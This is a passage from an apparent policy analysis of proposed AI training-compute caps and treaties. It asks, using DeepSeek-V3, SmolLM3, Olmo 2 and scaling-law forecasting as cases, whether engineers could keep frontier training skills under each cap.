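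At DeepSeek's speed, a pretraining run at the cap would need 8.1 million chip-hours. This would take 165 days on DeepSeek's cluster or 34 days on 10,000 chips, and would cost about $16 million. Many companies could afford that, so more than a few giant labs could gain experience training at the legal limit.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 65 billion active parameters on 26 trillion tokens. At the 60 tokens per active parameter that Nesov guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, the same compute could train a model with 167 billion active parameters, but on only 10 trillion tokens.

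### Routing tokens to experts

In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 divides the work among small networks called experts. One shared expert processes every token. A router scores 256 others for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

DeepSeek spread the 256 experts of each layer over 64 chips, four to a chip. If the router favours a few experts, their chips have too much to do and the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert *i* an adjustable bias, b_i, and chose the eight experts with the highest values of

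s_i + b_i

where s_i is the router's score. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affected only where tokens went. The original scores still determined how much weight each chosen expert's answer received.

DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 229 billion parameters. The new method raised the score on a school mathematics test from 70.7 to 74.5 and on a coding test from 40.2 to 46.3, while a general-knowledge score fell by about one point.

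### Calculating in 8 bits

DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of values, so software rescales each matrix to fit. If the whole matrix shares one scaling factor, a single huge value pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate factor for each strip of 128 intermediate values and each 128 × 128 block of parameters, which limited the effect of an extreme value to its own strip or block.

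The engineers also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, this caused errors of nearly 2%. To reduce these errors, they moved the partial sum to a 32-bit register after every 128 terms. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router, in higher-precision formats. In trials on models of about 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

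DeepSeek tried a simpler variant that used the 128 × 128 blocks for the correction signals that travel backwards through the model as well, but training broke down on a 16-billion-parameter model. If that model had 2.4 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's other small test models, the failed run of 300 billion tokens used about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the final run. In this case at least, a stability problem appeared at a scale that every proposed cap would allow.

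### Hiding the communication

The chips often had to send tokens to experts on other machines, which took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had alternated between calculating and communicating, they would have spent about half their time waiting. The engineers therefore cut the work into pieces and sent the data for one piece while the chips calculated another. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for this traffic.

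DeepSeek also designed the routing to suit the network. Each machine held eight chips, and the connections inside it carried 160 gigabytes per second, compared with 50 between machines. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines. The token crossed the slower connection once per machine, then reached the right chip over the faster one.

Dividing the layers among chips caused another kind of waiting. DeepSeek arranged its cluster as a pipeline of 16 groups of 128 chips, with each group responsible for some of the layers. The groups pass their results along like workers on an assembly line, and some of them have nothing to do while the line fills and empties. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. With 16 groups and a standard schedule it lasts

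15 × (F + B)

where F is the time one group needs to process a small batch forwards and B is the time it needs to work backwards through the batch. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of the line. Its bubble lasts

7 × (F&B + B − 3W)

where F&B is the time for a forward and a backward pass run together, and W is the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to the parameters, which can wait for a gap in the schedule.

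Suppose F is 1, B is 2, W is 1, and running two passes together saves no time, so that F&B is 3. DualPipe then cuts the bubble from 45 units to 14. An earlier published schedule, ZB1P, would cut it to 15. In this example, DualPipe therefore has little advantage unless running the passes together saves time, which is the purpose of overlapping calculation and communication. DualPipe also requires each chip to store two copies of its parameters.

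### Which skills the run exercised

DeepSeek-V3 offers evidence on most of the seven skills of frontier practice.

| Skill | What DeepSeek did | Compared with a larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collected 14.8 trillion tokens, with more mathematics, code and languages than before | Same in kind; about half the data Nesov guesses for Opus 4 |
| Architecture choice | Designed the expert layers and their routing | Same in kind |
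| Forecasting from small runs | Tried methods on smaller models first | Partly the same; no published prediction of the final loss |
| Parallel training | Routing across machines, overlap, DualPipe | Same in kind, on far fewer chips |
| Fault recovery | Published no log of failures | Unknown |
| Stability control | Made 8-bit training work; never had to go back to a saved copy | Same in kind, but with little practice at rescuing a run |
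| Post-training | Spent 5,000 chip-hours | Same methods, very little compute |

Parallel training is the most important entry. DeepSeek's run suggests that the strict standard in the first section, under which a run of this size might not count as practice in parallel training, is too strict. With 2,048 chips, communication already took as long as calculation, and the engineers had to solve this with methods that a larger team would recognise. They expect that overlapping the two will keep hiding almost all the communication in bigger models if the ratio of calculation to communication stays constant. This is plausible, but they had not tried it. Zhao and colleagues note that companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Keeping the ratio constant at that size may be much of the difficulty.

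A team can prepare for a run near the cap as DeepSeek did, by first testing its methods on smaller models. DeepSeek's trials of the routing method used about 7 × 10^22 FLOP each on the larger test model. The largest trial of 8-bit training used about 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the final run's compute. The methods then worked at full size. A 10^25 cap would permit all of these runs, including the final one.

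In a large training run, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, and the engineers may have to restart from a copy saved before the jump. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this never happened during the training of DeepSeek-V3. That reflects well on the preparation, especially with a new number format, but it also means that nobody at DeepSeek learned from this run how to save a failing one. The report also has no log of broken chips or cables, so we can't tell from it how much practice the engineers got in dealing with them.

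Post-training used very few chip-hours. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each question and learned from how each scored against the group's average. Much of the reasoning data came from an internal version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model. The chip-hours in the table may not include the compute used to generate that data, some of which would count towards the total under the EU's counting method.

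Al Ramiah and colleagues propose no separate limit for post-training, so a team could use all the compute left under the cap for it. After pretraining a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, the team would have 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP left, twice what it had already used. It could practise reinforcement learning on a far larger scale than DeepSeek did for this model.

### Later open-weight models below the cap

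Two models from 2025 are examples of what teams later built with compute in this range. The compute estimates come from MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which describes both models as near the frontier. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid runs of this size.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10^25 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
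| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 4 × 10^24 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^24 | 50% |

DeepSeek-V3 used the least compute and is the weakest of the three at hard mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 starts from the same pretrained model and adds much more reinforcement learning, but nearly all of its 4 × 10^24 FLOP is still the pretraining described above. The table doesn't show how much compute the reinforcement learning took, because the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 alone range from 3.3 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The amount was evidently modest, though, and a 10^25 cap would have permitted this training, which turned an ordinary chat model into one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025.

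OpenAI's model is weaker evidence of what developers could achieve under a cap, because the company had already trained larger models and could apply what it had learned from them to a small one. The model does show that a frontier laboratory found a run at half the cap worth doing even when no law limited the size of its runs.

### A shortage of chips is not a cap

DeepSeek's engineers had a limited number of deliberately slowed chips but no cap on how many operations they could perform. When chips are scarce, getting more work out of each chip-hour allows a better model. But under a cap that counts every operation equally, 8-bit arithmetic, overlap and DualPipe would save only time and money. Of the techniques described above, only the mixture of experts, with its improved routing, produces a better model from the same number of operations.

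A small team would still want the others, since few companies would accept a 165-day run if they could shorten it. But a laboratory with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days, or in a month at a tenth of the efficiency, so it might not bother to keep specialists in pipeline scheduling. The companies with the most hardware could therefore lose their parallel-training skills fastest.

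Serving customers would slow the decay. DeepSeek generates text for users on units of at least 320 chips, with the model's experts spread across machines, and a training cap does not restrict this work. A company that sells access to a large mixture-of-experts model has to keep solving some of the communication problems that also arise in training, though it does not have to keep a training run stable.

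Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of chips that can communicate, or the speed of their connections, to make illegal runs harder. These limits would hamper legal runs too. If regulators had halved the speed of DeepSeek's network, communication would have taken twice as long as calculation. The overlap could have hidden only half of it, so the run would have taken roughly twice as long. Engineers would then have had a strong reason to get better at training over slow connections. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind has already found a way to train with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which could make such limits ineffective.

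### Small runs or strong rivals

DeepSeek could also learn from larger models that other companies had trained. It could aim for the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it used GPT-4 Turbo, which probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, to judge answers in two of its evaluations. A worldwide cap would stop the supply of new models trained with that much compute, so no developer would have others ahead of it to learn from.

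DeepSeek's team clearly learned much of its skill in small runs. It had tested its attention and expert designs in DeepSeek-V2, a model with 21 billion active parameters, and tried out later ideas on models as small as one billion parameters. Its engineers wrote their own training software from scratch. None of this required a run above 10^25 FLOP. The team's ambition, though, came at least partly from competition at the frontier, since Zhao and colleagues describe DeepSeek as a start-up striving for state-of-the-art models against companies with far larger clusters.

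Companies would probably still compete under a cap, because they would want the best model they could train with 10^25 FLOP. But they would lose the evidence that larger models provide about which ideas are worth pursuing. It is hard to say how much this evidence mattered to DeepSeek. Some of the methods it borrowed, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, came from published research, and a cap on large runs would not stop researchers from publishing.

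A 10^25 FLOP cap leaves enough room for excellent engineering but does not guarantee it. People study DeepSeek-V3 because it succeeded, so it may not be typical of what teams achieve with that much room. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model, on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and still legal under the cap, yet the model scored lower on most of DeepSeek's tests.

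## A cap at 10^24 FLOP: the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The lowest cap in the treaty proposals, 10^24 FLOP, is less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. MIRI published the draft treaty in November 2025. A conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), followed in July 2026 with the same training limits.

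How much engineering stays legal under the draft treaty depends on its other rules as well as the height of the cap. The treaty would also restrict research and allow only approved methods in most training runs of any size, so engineers could reuse known methods but not develop new ones.

### The limits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
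| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules through a technical body. Before a run in the monitored range, a team would have to hand over its training code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then visit the site, and training could start only if both approved it in writing. The technical body could ask for saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

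The post-training limit is mainly for existing models. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, because otherwise a company could keep improving a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The limit still allows a good deal of work. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 450 billion tokens. For a model with 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, it is enough for about 37 billion tokens.

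Under the treaty's counting method, an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so a team gains no extra legal compute by mastering 8-bit training. The definition of a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which engineers train many copies of a model with different settings and keep the best. A search with 100 runs of 2 × 10^20 FLOP each could therefore count as a single run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. The EU's method, by contrast, leaves exploratory work out of the total.

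The main change in 2026 came in April, when MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes for unmonitored clusters, the combined memory of 16 H100s. This was meant to make it harder to train a large model secretly on many small clusters connected over the internet. The limit also affects honest users of newer chips. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the largest unmonitored cluster of H200s falls from 16 chips to nine.

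The technical body could authorise exceptions to the cap for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, used about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and might qualify. Engineers on such projects could practise parallel training and fault recovery at a scale that the treaty would forbid for chatbots.

### Why MIRI chose these numbers

In a separate post explaining its thresholds, MIRI starts from the premise that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but researchers have no dependable way to tell from the loss whether a model will have an ability such as doing AI research unaided. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI admits that its cap is a bet that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available when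 the treaty begins, would not be enough to train a superintelligence.

Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for caution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It set the cap well below the 2025 frontier, although it did not think the models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. Companies had begun to say they could no longer rule out their models helping novices make biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI took this as a sign that the margin was small. It accepts that too low a cap would sacrifice a great deal of value.

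Progress in algorithms is another reason for a low cap. MIRI expected a treaty to take effect in one or two years, and by then a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of this yearly factor ranging from 3 to 60. If the cap started a hundredfold below the danger level, the slowest rate would use up that margin in about four years and the fastest in about 14 months.

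A higher cap would be easier to monitor, since inspectors are much more likely to notice 100,000 chips performing 10^26 FLOP than 1,000 chips performing 10^24. MIRI gave this advantage little weight. It relies partly on the cluster limit, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization. One reader of MIRI's post objected that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day, and that a sensible plan should not depend on enforcing a limit that low. If the reader is right, no cap in this range would be safe, regardless of its effect on engineering skills.

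The lower thresholds are meant to spare hobbyists. Few people would reach 10^22 FLOP by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

MIRI's post on the thresholds does not discuss whether engineers would keep their skills. The commentary on the draft treaty mostly treats skilled people as a risk to manage. Inspectors would interview former frontier researchers and track where they work. For those who lose their jobs, the commentary points to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in the 1990s to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. The commentary discusses breakout time, the time a violator would need to go from permitted work to a forbidden result, only in terms of hardware. For example, destroying chips would lengthen it because a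 violator would first have to make new ones.

This gap matters because Scher and colleagues say the halt could last for decades. By then, most of the engineers who had carried out frontier runs would have retired or moved on. MIRI might welcome this loss of experience because it would slow violators, but it would also slow a lawful return to large-scale training.

### What the approved-methods rule leaves

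Monitored runs could use only methods on a list the technical body would maintain. The list would cover model architectures, optimizers (algorithms that adjust the parameters), ways of selecting and generating data, ways of dividing work among chips, and reinforcement learning. It would not cover methods that don't change the parameters, such as better prompts. MIRI expects the list to contain algorithms that existed before the treaty. Inspectors would treat a newer algorithm as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

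Frontier laboratories often keep their best methods secret. To use one in a monitored run, a laboratory would presumably have to disclose it to inspectors from two governments and ask for it to be added to the list. Some companies would rather leave such a method unused, so know-how that only a few people have could be lost first.

The treaty would also restrict research, because a compute cap does little good for long if algorithms keep improving. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft covers work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient or models much more capable, along with research into better AI chips and into training across scattered sites. Some of this work would be illegal, and the rest would continue under monitoring. Countries would also have to prevent people from funding, publishing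 or teaching the prohibited research. Applied work, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, writes that under the draft treaty, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models but could not do research to advance the frontier. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate covers research, not routine training, although the same people do both in most laboratories.

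The seven skills of frontier practice would fare differently under these rules:

| Skill | What a monitored run would exercise | What would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collecting and cleaning text by known methods | New ways of selecting or generating data |
| Architecture choice | Choosing sizes and settings for a known design | Inventing designs |
| Forecasting from small runs | Fitting loss curves and checking them up to 10^24 FLOP | Checking them on larger runs |
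| Parallel training | Known ways of dividing a model among chips | New ones, as DualPipe was in 2024 |
| Fault recovery | Almost everything that a run of this size requires | Very little |
| Stability control | Spotting trouble and applying known remedies | Devising new remedies |
| Post-training | Known methods, up to 10^23 FLOP | New forms of reinforcement learning |

Repetition preserves operational skills best, because a team that has to keep a thousand chips working for a month gets the same practice whether its model is original or a copy. MIRI notes that scaling laws could support solid predictions if algorithms and data stopped changing, so forecasting might even become easier. Skill at choosing architectures would suffer most, because an engineer who has only picked from a list may understand how to build each design but not how anyone arrived at it.

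Companies might also have little reason to pretrain models under the cap, even though it would be legal. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the treaty would let people keep using them, so a new model trained under the cap would usually be worse than one already available. Businesses would still want to update old models with recent facts or adapt them to particular jobs, and both count as post-training. Post-training might therefore stay in wide use while pretraining became rare. Governments that wanted to preserve pretraining skills would probably have to pay for the runs themselves.

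### SmolLM3: a run at a fifth of the cap

SmolLM3 is a small language model that Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, released in July 2025. It has about 3 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 11 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The treaty would allow a run of this size under monitoring. In *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long account of the project, Ben Allal, Tunstall and colleagues (2025) are unusually frank about what went wrong.

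The team trained the model on 384 H100s for about a month. Training slowed sharply within a day of the launch. The data set took up 24 terabytes, and the shared storage system had started to delete parts of it to save space, so the chips had to wait while the system fetched the deleted parts again. The engineers copied the data onto each machine's own drives. They also kept a spare machine with the data already loaded so they could replace a broken one without delay.

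Training still slowed down occasionally. The engineers traced this to the data loader, the software that feeds text to the chips. It built an index that grew with the planned length of the run, so they had not seen the problem in short tests. They switched to a different loader, but the loss became noisy because the new one did not shuffle the text properly. They fixed this by shuffling the data in advance.

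The worst fault appeared later, after about a trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but SmolLM3 was scoring below its predecessor, SmolLM2, at the same stage of training, even though SmolLM2 was little more than half the size. The engineers eventually found an error in their tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several chips. Every chip in a group had used the same random seed, so the pieces of a matrix had started out with identical numbers. SmolLM2 had been small enough to train without tensor parallelism, so the error had not affected it. The fix was tiny, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning, losing about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP of training, or 9% of a full run.

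| Part of the project | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 |
| Trial runs | 115,200 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 |
| Total | 437,760 |

These faults came from storage, software and a known technique that the team had set up wrongly, not from a new kind of algorithm, and a team repeating an approved recipe on a different cluster could easily run into similar ones. This is good evidence that engineers would still do fault recovery and debugging in monitored runs. But the treaty would slow repairs, because inspectors would approve the code before the run started and the technical body would agree in advance to a set of small changes. Those changes might include a new data loader, but a restart with a different initialization could well need fresh approval, while 384 chips stood idle.

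The trial runs are more vulnerable. They took about a quarter of the project's chip-hours, and the team used them to compare designs and data mixtures to find a better model. Under the treaty, some of these comparisons might count as restricted research. Others would have little purpose if the team had to use a listed recipe.

A training run far below the cap could still be illegal if an agreement also restricted training data. Scher suggests limiting computer code to 5% of the training data as one way to prevent models from automating AI research. SmolLM3's recipe would exceed that limit, since code made up 12% of its data at first and 24% in the last stage. The draft treaty contains no such rule.

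### Olmo 2 32B: just over the line

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the data, code and intermediate copies of its Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Team OLMo, 2025) gives the training compute for each size of Olmo 2. The version with 13 billion parameters took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and would be legal, but the version with 32 billion took 1.3 × 10^24, which is 30% over the cap.

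The larger model exceeded the cap only slightly. The institute trained it on about 6.6 trillion tokens, counting several versions of the last stage that it averaged together. Stopping at 5.2 trillion would have kept the run under the cap, and the engineers would still have faced nearly all the same problems. They used 1,280 H100s, more than three times as many as the SmolLM3 team, and processed about 1,800 tokens per second on each chip. At that rate the whole run takes about a month, in line with the 29 days on 1,000 chips that the first section gives for 10^24 FLOP. So a team working just below the cap can get a month's practice on more than a hundred eight-chip machines.

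The Olmo team also did the kind of work that the treaty might stop. An earlier Olmo model had sudden jumps in its loss, and the engineers found several partial remedies, such as removing documents with long stretches of repeated text, choosing the initial parameters differently and moving the steps that keep values within a normal range. Most of these ideas already existed elsewhere, so they could have been on an approved list. But the engineers discovered which combination worked by running experiments on how to train general-purpose models better. Inspectors would have to decide whether those experiments were maintenance or capability research, and the draft leaves the boundary to the technical body.

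### If the cap were 10^22 FLOP

In the draft treaty, monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP. Nobody has proposed that level as a general cap, but American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission for a larger run. If they did so often, 10^22 FLOP would become the cap in practice.

Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, or in 18 days at the slower speed used in the first section. The compute is enough for very different models, depending on how the team divides it between parameters and tokens:

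| Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 185 billion | 20 |
| 3 billion | 560 billion | 185 |
| 1 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1,700 |
| 360 million | 4.6 trillion | 13,000 |

A real example close to the last row is the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model, which Hugging Face trained on 4 trillion tokens using about 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. It is weak by 2026 standards, but its makers had to collect and filter trillions of tokens, choose an architecture, watch the loss and turn the pretrained model into an assistant. A small team could go through this whole cycle several times a year on its own 16 chips. An engineer at a frontier laboratory may work on only one part of a single run in that time, so small runs could be a good way to train beginners.

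The treaty's compute limits also leave plenty of room for experiments. The SmolLM3 team tested design changes by training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or a little over three days on 16 H100s. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. This is why MIRI does not rely on a compute limit alone. A cap of 10^22 FLOP without research restrictions would leave much algorithm research legal, although some methods that look good in small tests fail in large ones.

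Practice with hardware would shrink much more. Sixteen H100s usually fit in two machines, and a small model can train with a complete copy on every chip, so the team might never need to split a model across chips. Two machines can easily run for two weeks without a fault. A team with access to a monitored site could still launch a run on 1,000 chips, but it would reach 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours. That is enough time to practise starting a job and connecting the chips, but not to learn how to keep them working for weeks.

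Some faults would also remain hidden. The SmolLM3 team noticed its seed error only after 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A cap of 10^22 FLOP would have ended the run at about 560 billion tokens, and the engineers might have accepted a slightly disappointing model without learning of the error.

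## What small runs teach about large ones: GPT-4 and later tests

The best evidence that a low cap would preserve useful skill is how developers already plan their largest runs. Training a frontier model a dozen times and keeping the best copy would be too expensive, so engineers make most of their choices on small models and use them to predict how the large one will turn out. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, nearly all developers work this way, for example when choosing a mixture of training data, although the results are not always reliable.

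### GPT-4's forecast

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available, in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the run was too large for much tuning, so the company developed training software and methods that behave predictably on small and large models alike. The team fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The team made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and it was accurate.

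OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the small models used at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP each. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could complete one of these small runs in under four days. All the small runs behind the loss forecast would be legal under any cap discussed so far, although GPT-4 would exceed a cap of 10^25.

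The team also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They based the predictions on models trained with up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, twice what a 10^22 cap would allow. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method also needs problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because nobody can estimate a pass rate from zero successes. It therefore could not forecast abilities that the small models lacked altogether, which are the ones that worry people who want a cap.

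OpenAI's engineers had already trained GPT-3 and other large models, so we can't tell from their success whether a team that had only done small runs could have made the same forecast.

### How a scaling-law fit works

OpenAI's curve for the loss has this form:

L(C) = E + A / C^γ

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and γ describe how the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Engineers estimate E, A and γ from small runs.

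Suppose a team measures these losses, which are invented:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.70 | |
| 10^20 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 10^21 | 2.19 | 0.21 |

The second improvement is 0.7 times the first. If every further tenfold increase in compute also brings 0.7 times the previous improvement, the improvements still to come add up to

0.21 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 0.49

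The floor is then 2.19 − 0.49 = 1.70. After four tenfold increases in compute, to 10^25 FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.49 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.12, so the team forecasts a loss of 1.70 + 0.12 = 1.82. The factor of 0.7 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.155, which is realistic. In its survey of earlier work, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives about 0.154 for one widely used fit with a floor.

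The predicted loss depends heavily on the choice of curve. Nearly all the studies in that survey found an exponent of about 0.05 when they fitted a curve without a floor. A curve of this kind through the first and last points of the example has nearly the same exponent, but it predicts a loss of 1.44 at 10^25 FLOP, which is impossible if the floor is 1.70.

Small errors also grow in extrapolation. If the team had measured 2.20 instead of 2.19 in the third run, the estimated floor would rise to 1.80 and the forecast to 1.88. The original curve reaches 1.88 at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, so an error of 0.01 in one small run would make the large run look no better than one with a fifteenth of its compute. Real fits use many more runs, which reduces the problem. A larger check run would also help. At 10^23 FLOP, the two curves predict 1.94 and 1.98, so the team could find out which was right, but a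 10^22 cap would forbid that run.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same problem in real models. They fitted several curves to separate samples of runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely.

Lourie and colleagues argue that models this small can be useful for forecasting if they are tuned well, and that poor tuning explains why many researchers think otherwise. Small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive.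 About 8% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A low cap leaves plenty of compute for this tuning, since the smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip.

As a test, the researchers asked whether a model's normalization steps should go before or after the main calculation in each block. The field had taken nearly three years to settle on "before". Their experiment used about as much compute as a handful of runs on a model with a billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which is legal under every cap even if a regulator counted the whole search as one run. The small runs also favoured "before", but not decisively. When the researchers fitted each design's curve with its own floor, "after" came out ahead at sizes beyond those tested. They discounted this result, partly because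 "after" was harder to tune throughout. They also knew the accepted answer in advance, which an engineer making a new decision would not.

### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Engineers would like to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In an ordinary network this fails, because the best learning rate changes with the network's width, the number of values each layer handles at once. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best rate changed about tenfold as a simple network's width grew from 256 to 8,192.

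Their remedy is to rescale the settings so that the best values stay the same. They illustrate this with sums of independent random numbers, each typically about 1 in size. A sum of 100 such numbers is typically about 10, and a sum of 10,000 is typically about 100. To bring the sums back to about 1, an engineer has to multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.01. But if the engineer writes the multiplier as α/√n, where n is how many numbers there are, the best α is 1 in both cases. Yang and colleagues worked out similar rules for the starting values and learning rates of each kind of layer.

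They then tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. If the large model was trained on 300 billion tokens, like the full-sized GPT-3, its pretraining took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the tuning about 8 × 10^20. The large model beat OpenAI's published 6.7-billion-parameter model and roughly matched one twice as large. In tests with translation models and the language model BERT, training broke down when the researchers copied settings without rescaling.

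The GPT-3 comparison was imperfect. The researchers' own baseline mistakenly used a different form of attention from the new model. The new model also kept failing in 16-bit arithmetic, so they switched it to 32-bit, which may have helped it. Some settings do not transfer, especially those that stop a model from memorising its training data, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. Even so, Apple researchers used a simplified version of the method for the 2025 forecasts described below.

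### Making small models fail like large ones

Under the first section's strict standard, small runs would not count as practice in stability control if the hard cases appear only in large models. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) that engineers can deliberately create some of the hard cases in small models.

One training failure involves attention, the part of a model that scores how relevant other tokens are to the current one. If the scores grow too large, the model attends to only one token and training fails. Researchers had seen this happen in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced it in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. The large model's remedy, which normalizes the inputs to the score calculation, worked just as well in the small ones. They also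 reproduced another known failure in a model with 2.4 million parameters.

They also predicted a failure before it happened. In their small runs, training had broken down whenever the largest attention score passed 10,000. They fitted a curve to the scores at different model sizes and concluded that, without the remedy, a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model, it failed with a score close to the curve. A full run of that size at their usual settings takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP.

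They also found that the gradients, which tell the optimizer how to change each parameter, became smaller as the models grew. In the largest models, the gradients approached 10^-8, a constant that a standard optimizer adds to avoid dividing by zero. When gradients are that small, the constant makes the updates too small, a problem that researchers had hardly documented. Lowering the constant to 10^-15 improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model.

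This is good evidence that engineers could practise much of stability control under even the lowest caps. But it covers only gradual failures, not the sudden jumps in loss that troubled the Olmo team. Engineers also have to know which quantity to watch, and they first learned about the attention problem from a large run. Raising the learning rate also does not reproduce hardware and network faults.

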